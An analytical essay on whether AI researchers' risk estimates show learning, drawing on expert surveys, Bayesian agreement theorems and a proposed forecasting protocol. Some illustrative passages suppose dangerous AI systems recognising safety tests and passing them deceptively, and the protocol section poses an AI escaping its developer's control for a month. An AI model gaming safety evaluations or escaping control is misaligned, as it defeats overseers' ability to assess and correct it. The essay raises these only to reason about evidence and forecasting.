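In a more recent survey, which dealt with policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, Sandle (2026) reported on November 7 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

This figure can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. One researcher might want a slowdown because they put the risk of extinction at 60%, another because they put it at 2% and consider that far too high, and a third only because they worry about jobs. All three would be in the majority, so a survey could find wide agreement about policy in a field whose risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Conversely, two people who both estimate 5% may disagree about whether slowing down would help.

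The result also does not show how much opinion has changed since the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents to that survey thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. Someone who expects large benefits can still want to reach them more slowly. To find out how many researchers have changed their minds, surveys would need to ask the same question in both years.

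### Why public statements are not a sample

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged the risk from current models to be low, Common Dreams reported. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more the same month and called that "ridiculously high", according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

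Others gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The statements came close together because one event prompted many of them. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts and described how his announcement had led others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. A cluster of warnings can appear without any change in what researchers believe if people who were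 already worried speak out at the same time.

A survey team knows how many people it invited and how many replied, but nobody knows how many of these researchers' colleagues hold lower estimates and said nothing. A list of nine worried experts would look the same whether 2% or 60% of their colleagues agreed with them. Journalists also choose whom to quote. A reporter with access to the names of respondents to ESPAI's 2023 survey could have filled a long article with either the roughly 1,000 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance or the roughly 1,100 who gave it less than 5%.

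The numbers are hard to combine. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, so it is a stronger claim than the same percentage with no deadline. "Above 10%" and "at least 10%" are lower bounds, and someone who gives either answer might think the risk is 12% or 70%. Nobody can calculate an interquartile range, or even a reliable median, from such answers.

People may also adjust what they say to their audience. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and a participant in the online discussion of the 2021 polls recalled giving lower figures to people who might be put off by high ones. Someone who has just resigned in protest may feel pressure to give higher figures. An anonymous poll of all the research staff at one of these companies would avoid most of these problems if it also counted those who declined to answer.

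## How to tell whether a field is learning

A field is learning when evidence moves its members' beliefs closer to the truth. Nobody will know before 2100 whether AI causes extinction by then, so researchers cannot yet check their estimates against the outcome. Agreement is not a reliable substitute for that check, because researchers can converge on a wrong answer, and their estimates can grow further apart even as each one gets closer to the right answer.

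### Agreement without learning

Scientists sometimes learn the wrong thing from good data, which researchers on global environmental change call negative learning. In the early 1980s, as chemists measured the reactions between gases in the stratosphere more precisely, their projections of ozone loss fell. A 1982 evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences put the global loss at 5–9% in 100 years if use of chlorofluorocarbons kept growing at its 1977 rate, according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*. Three years later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%.

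The 1982 figure was a global total and the 1985 figure covered a single region in spring, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the losses occurred in a part of the atmosphere that no study had predicted would be sensitive to chlorine. The models left out the reactions on polar cloud particles that cause the hole, and better measurements of the other reactions could not reveal the missing ones.

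Estimates of AI risk could converge without researchers learning anything. Suppose two researchers put the chance that a system is dangerous at 1% and 50%. Both believe that a safe system is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to pass a certain kind of safety test, and the system passes three of them. Each researcher should then divide their odds of danger by 729 (9 × 9 × 9), which lowers their estimates to about 0.001% and 0.14%. But if dangerous systems in fact recognise these tests and pass them as often as safe ones do, the three passes were no evidence of safety, even though the gap between the two estimates has shrunk from 49 percentage points to about 0.14.

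Learning can also push estimates apart. If a result really does triple the odds of extinction and everyone reads it correctly, a researcher at 1% moves to about 3% and one at 10% moves to 25%. If instead two researchers both start at 10% and read the same event in opposite ways, one might double their odds and end at about 18%, while the other halves theirs and ends at about 5%.

| What happens | Estimates before | Estimates after | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
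|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correctly triple their odds | 1% and 10% | 2.9% and 25% | 9, then 22 | 11, then 11 |
| One doubles their odds, the other halves them | 10% and 10% | 18.2% and 5.3% | 0, then 13 | 1, then 4 |
| Both trust three worthless tests | 1% and 50% | 0.001% and 0.14% | 49, then 0.14 | 99, then 99 |

In the top two rows, the gap grows by the same 13 percentage points, although the researchers agree about the evidence in one case and disagree completely in the other. Measuring the gap in log-odds separates these two cases, because the ratio between the researchers' odds changes only when they read the evidence differently. But it doesn't separate the first row from the last. In both, the researchers read the evidence the same way, and you would have to know how well the tests worked to tell that only one pair was learning.

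### When opinions must merge

Under some conditions, people who follow Bayes' rule are bound to agree in the end. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a modern proof. Two people start with different probabilities for everything that might happen, then watch the same endless stream of data. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, both can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will merge. This means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event, known as the total variation distance, will shrink to zero.

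QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, though strictly a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias. A sceptic first expects 11% heads and an optimist 89%. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart, but they still disagree about the distant future, and the total variation distance has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. The sceptic would give a roughly 38% chance that the coin's long-run share of heads is above about 64%, and the optimist would give 62%.

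AI researchers could agree about next year's systems long before they agree about the end of the century. Even among rational people, the gap between estimates can be expected to grow for a while, so one year of widening estimates doesn't prove that a field has stopped learning.

AI risk doesn't fit the theorem's conditions well. The theorem assumes that people agree on which outcomes are possible, but anyone who really means 0% has ruled out an outcome that others consider possible. It also assumes an endless supply of data. The sceptic and the optimist saw 600 flips of the same coin, but nobody will be able to observe hundreds of civilisations building advanced AI.

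### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

Even unlimited data may not produce agreement if people are unsure what the data mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models two people who want to know whether the world is in state A or state B. Both see the same long sequence of signals, each either a or b. In the standard model, each person is sure how often signal a appears in each state, so its long-run frequency reveals the state.

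Acemoglu and colleagues gave both people some doubt about those frequencies. The two people still learn exactly how often *a* appears, but that frequency could now occur in either state, so each person has to judge which state makes it more likely.

Suppose two researchers each put the chance that advanced AI systems are dangerous at 10%, and over many years the systems pass 95% of their safety tests. One researcher thinks a 95% pass rate is three times as likely if the systems are safe. The other thinks dangerous systems would be better than safe ones at passing the tests, so the same pass rate is three times as likely if the systems are dangerous. The first researcher's estimate falls to about 4%, and the second's rises to 25%. Thousands of further tests with the same pass rate won't bring their estimates any closer, because both already know the pass rate.

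For every standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues construct a version with a vanishingly small amount of doubt in which two people are each nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that they will still disagree, because each expects the other to get it wrong. In their main example, however, agreement survives if people consider very unexpected frequencies extremely unlikely, as under a normal distribution, but not if their doubts have heavier tails.

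Agreement can also be temporary. Early data are coarse, and both people interpret them in much the same way, so their beliefs can stay close for long periods before finer detail makes them diverge. A field whose estimates are converging could be in such a period.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that more evidence of the same kind can reverse what the evidence implies. Their example is a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like conclusive evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. An AI system that passed every safety test with a perfect score might similarly raise doubts about the tests.

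This may partly explain why, as Karger and colleagues report, four months of debate in XPT did not materially move either side. Participants could share their evidence and arguments and still disagree about what the evidence meant. On a smaller scale, LEAP's panellists drew opposite conclusions about regulation from Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model.

### How much a rational person's estimate should move

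Nobody can yet check an extinction estimate against the outcome, but it is possible to check how the estimate changes over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the principle that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure uncertainty by p(1−p), and movement by the squared change in p, added up over time. For a person who updates rationally:

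expected total of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1−p)

The proof is short. If an estimate moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

If rational people expected their next estimate to be higher or lower than their present one, they would already have changed it. The average value of p − q is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

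Two coin tosses show how this works. The chance that both will land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, which is a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

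A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% has an uncertainty of 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95). That is also the total movement they should expect in their estimate before they learn the answer, measured as the sum of squared changes. Someone who goes from 5% to 15% and back every year will pass that total in under two and a half years without becoming any more certain.

One such record proves little, because a rational person can also receive a run of contradictory news. A rational person has at most a 5% chance of moving at least 20 times the expected amount, but at this rate the researcher would take about 48 years to move that far. Analysts therefore need to pool many people's forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. If 300 panellists each changed their estimate by five percentage points between rounds, the total would grow by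 0.75 each time, so the organisers would need five rounds to reach 3. Even five rounds may be too few, because panellists react to the same news and are not 300 independent cases.

Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose estimates moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In simple models, excess movement comes from overreacting to news or neglecting earlier knowledge, while too little movement comes from underreaction or strong confirmation bias. Large random errors in people's answers also look like excess movement.

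Analysts can't run this test on ESPAI's medians because it requires each person's successive estimates, and every wave surveyed a new sample. Averages also hide individual movement even when the same people respond each time. When the two researchers at 10% moved to about 18% and 5%, their average squared change was about 0.0045. Their mean rose from 10% to about 11.7%, a squared change of about 0.0003. A median can stay at 5% while individual estimates change.

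The test also requires the event to stay the same. ESPAI's question about "the next 100 years" wouldn't work even if the same people answered it each time, because its deadline moves with each survey. LEAP's catastrophe questions have fixed deadlines but are conditional on slow or rapid progress, and a rational person may expect a conditional estimate to drift. The test would need panellists' unconditional estimates.

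Passing the test doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything. Someone who never changes their estimate passes perfectly, because the movement in their estimate and the fall in their uncertainty are both zero.

### Earlier dates and the same risk

AI researchers' forecasts of timing changed far more than their median estimate of risk between 2022 and 2023, according to Grace and colleagues.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
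|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which full automation of labour has a 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years before 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. Neither of the changes after 2022 is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for full automation, among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities). Researchers also brought forward their forecasts for 21 of 32 narrower tasks, though the average for all 32 moved by only one year.

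Much of this change was probably a response to evidence, since it followed the launch of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress. But the forecasts for full automation don't look like steady learning, because they moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier.

The dates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities expected HLMI in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years expected it in 34. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. But even 34 years is shorter than the 37 that the two groups combined gave in 2022, so the expected date does seem to have moved earlier.

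Results also depend on the method of analysis. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the 2023 answers about HLMI and full automation and used medians instead of means, which put a 50% chance of automation by 2073. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski also found that answers about full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. A 13-year shift in the average is modest compared with this disagreement.

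Augenblick and Rabin's test can't show whether the 13-year change in the forecast was an overreaction. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which gives their movements a natural scale, but a forecast year has no upper limit. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of changes in an expected value could be rational under some assumptions about the evidence.

The unchanged 5% median doesn't show that researchers ignored what earlier dates might mean for risk. The question covers the long run and is conditional on HLMI existing. A researcher who thinks the arrival date doesn't affect the danger could move their HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 and keep the same risk estimate without contradiction.

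Many researchers probably think the date makes some difference, but the difference may be small. Someone might share the LEAP experts' medians for catastrophe by 2100 (2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid) and consider only those two scenarios. Doubling their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40% would then raise their overall estimate only from 3.6% to 5.2%, and if they round to the nearest 5%, they will answer 5% both times.

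A real change of mind about risk could therefore be too small to show in the median. It could also have been offset by something else, such as chatbots turning out easier to control than researchers had expected. The same medians would also fit a failure to learn, in which researchers never connected their two answers.

The individual answers from 2023 could help explain why the median risk estimate stayed stable while the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier. If people who expected HLMI sooner also gave higher risks, the stable median would suggest that something offset the effect of the earlier dates. If there was no link, researchers probably treat timing and danger as separate subjects.

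### Forecasts that have come due

XPT's participants forecast the answers to 172 questions in 2022, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute summarises the check of those forecasts that it published in September 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

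| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes are far from independent, because rapid improvement in language models drove them all. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, which would be valid only if the outcomes were independent, gives about 65 to 1.

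The errors did not come from a general pessimism about technology, because both groups expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

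The correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that accuracy would indicate whose long-term estimates to trust, but it didn't, because the people who had forecast well were neither more nor less worried than the rest.

This is a fairly weak test of who is right about AI. Most participants were similarly accurate, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and the accuracy scores cover subjects as different as bioweapons and carbon capture. A comparison using only the AI questions would be more relevant, but there are so few of them that luck would strongly affect the result.

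A clear result about how fast AI is advancing wouldn't settle the argument about its danger. When XPT's superforecasters assumed transformative AI by 2070, they still put the probability of extinction below the AI experts' median.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

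### The same panel nine months later

In the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth wave in April and May 2026, LEAP's panellists rated the impact AI is likely to have by 2040. On their scale, a "technology of the decade" is level 7 and a technology of the century is level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

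The gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts. That would be expected if people learn from their mistakes, because XPT's superforecasters had underestimated AI more than its experts had. But the superforecasters may simply have deferred to the experts, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

Over the nine months, about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved further up and 11% moved further down. Large moves in both directions are hard to explain if everyone read the news in the same way, though careless answering may account for some of them.

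The institute described only the impact question as a repeat, so this wave's dates for AGI are a baseline, even though the report's title presents it as an update of AI timelines. The definition requires a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

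Panellists also forecast a number that will be known much sooner. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model completes with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take a human. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the expected increase had happened in less than three weeks, which suggests that the panel was still underestimating how fast AI was improving.

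### Climate sensitivity as a comparison

Climate scientists have spent decades trying to narrow their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put it at 1.5–4.5°C. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 2.5–4.0°C, half as wide. In between, the IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, when estimates based on recent warming came out low.

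These ranges show what an expert panel thought plausible, not how far apart individual scientists were, so they aren't comparable with an interquartile range of survey answers. The range narrowed because by 2021 the IPCC could combine studies of clouds and other feedbacks, records of warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence from the distant past. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between them is much better evidence of learning than agreement between people who have read the same papers. Estimates of extinction risk from AI are not based on a comparable set of independent measurements.

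### A protocol for measuring learning

A survey designed to detect learning would need to question the same several hundred people about once a year. Questioning a fresh sample each time as well would show whether this panel had drifted away from the rest of the field. The central question should ask for the overall probability of catastrophe by a fixed date, such as 2100, in exactly the same words each time.

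Respondents should be able to give very small probabilities, as odds if they prefer, and anyone who answers zero should have to confirm it. The organisers could then report changes in both percentage points and log-odds. To measure how much answers vary when nothing has happened, they could put the question to a random tenth of the panel again two weeks later. If each answer has a random error of three percentage points, the average squared change between rounds will be too high by 0.0018. A real change of five points adds only 0.0025, so without correcting for this error, much of the apparent movement could be noise.

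Panellists should write down their reasons in every round. The Forecasting Research Institute found that similar forecasts in LEAP's fourth wave rested on very different reasoning. A panellist who raises their estimate from 5% to 10% and cites a particular experiment may have learned from it. If half the panel cites that experiment as a reason for more concern and half for less, they disagree about how to interpret the evidence, and more experiments of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement.

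The most useful addition would be questions that resolve within a few years and are linked to the long-term estimates. LEAP's scenarios are a start, because they show how the pace of AI progress would change panellists' estimates. *Conditional Trees*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, covers how to generate informative forecasting questions. Suppose a researcher puts extinction by 2100 at 10%. The organisers ask whether an AI system will escape its developer's control for at least a month before the end of 2028. The researcher gives this a 30% chance and says that their extinction estimate would rise to 20% if it happened. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to about 5.7% if it doesn't happen, since 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 10%.

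By Augenblick and Rabin's identity, the expected squared movement in the researcher's estimate equals the uncertainty that the answer to such a question would remove on average. Here that is 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.7 × 0.043², or about 0.0043, which is about 5% of the researcher's uncertainty of 0.09. A single question can't settle much, but a panel could answer a dozen of them every year.

Another researcher might also start at 10% but think that an escape would frighten governments into acting. They might go down to 5% if it happened and up to about 12% if it didn't. An ordinary survey would record the two researchers as agreeing, while the linked question shows in advance that the same event would make their estimates diverge. At the end of 2028, the organisers could score both forecasts of the escape and check whether each researcher's estimate of extinction had moved as they had predicted. Anyone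 who had predicted a move to 20% but stayed at 10% would have to explain what else had changed.
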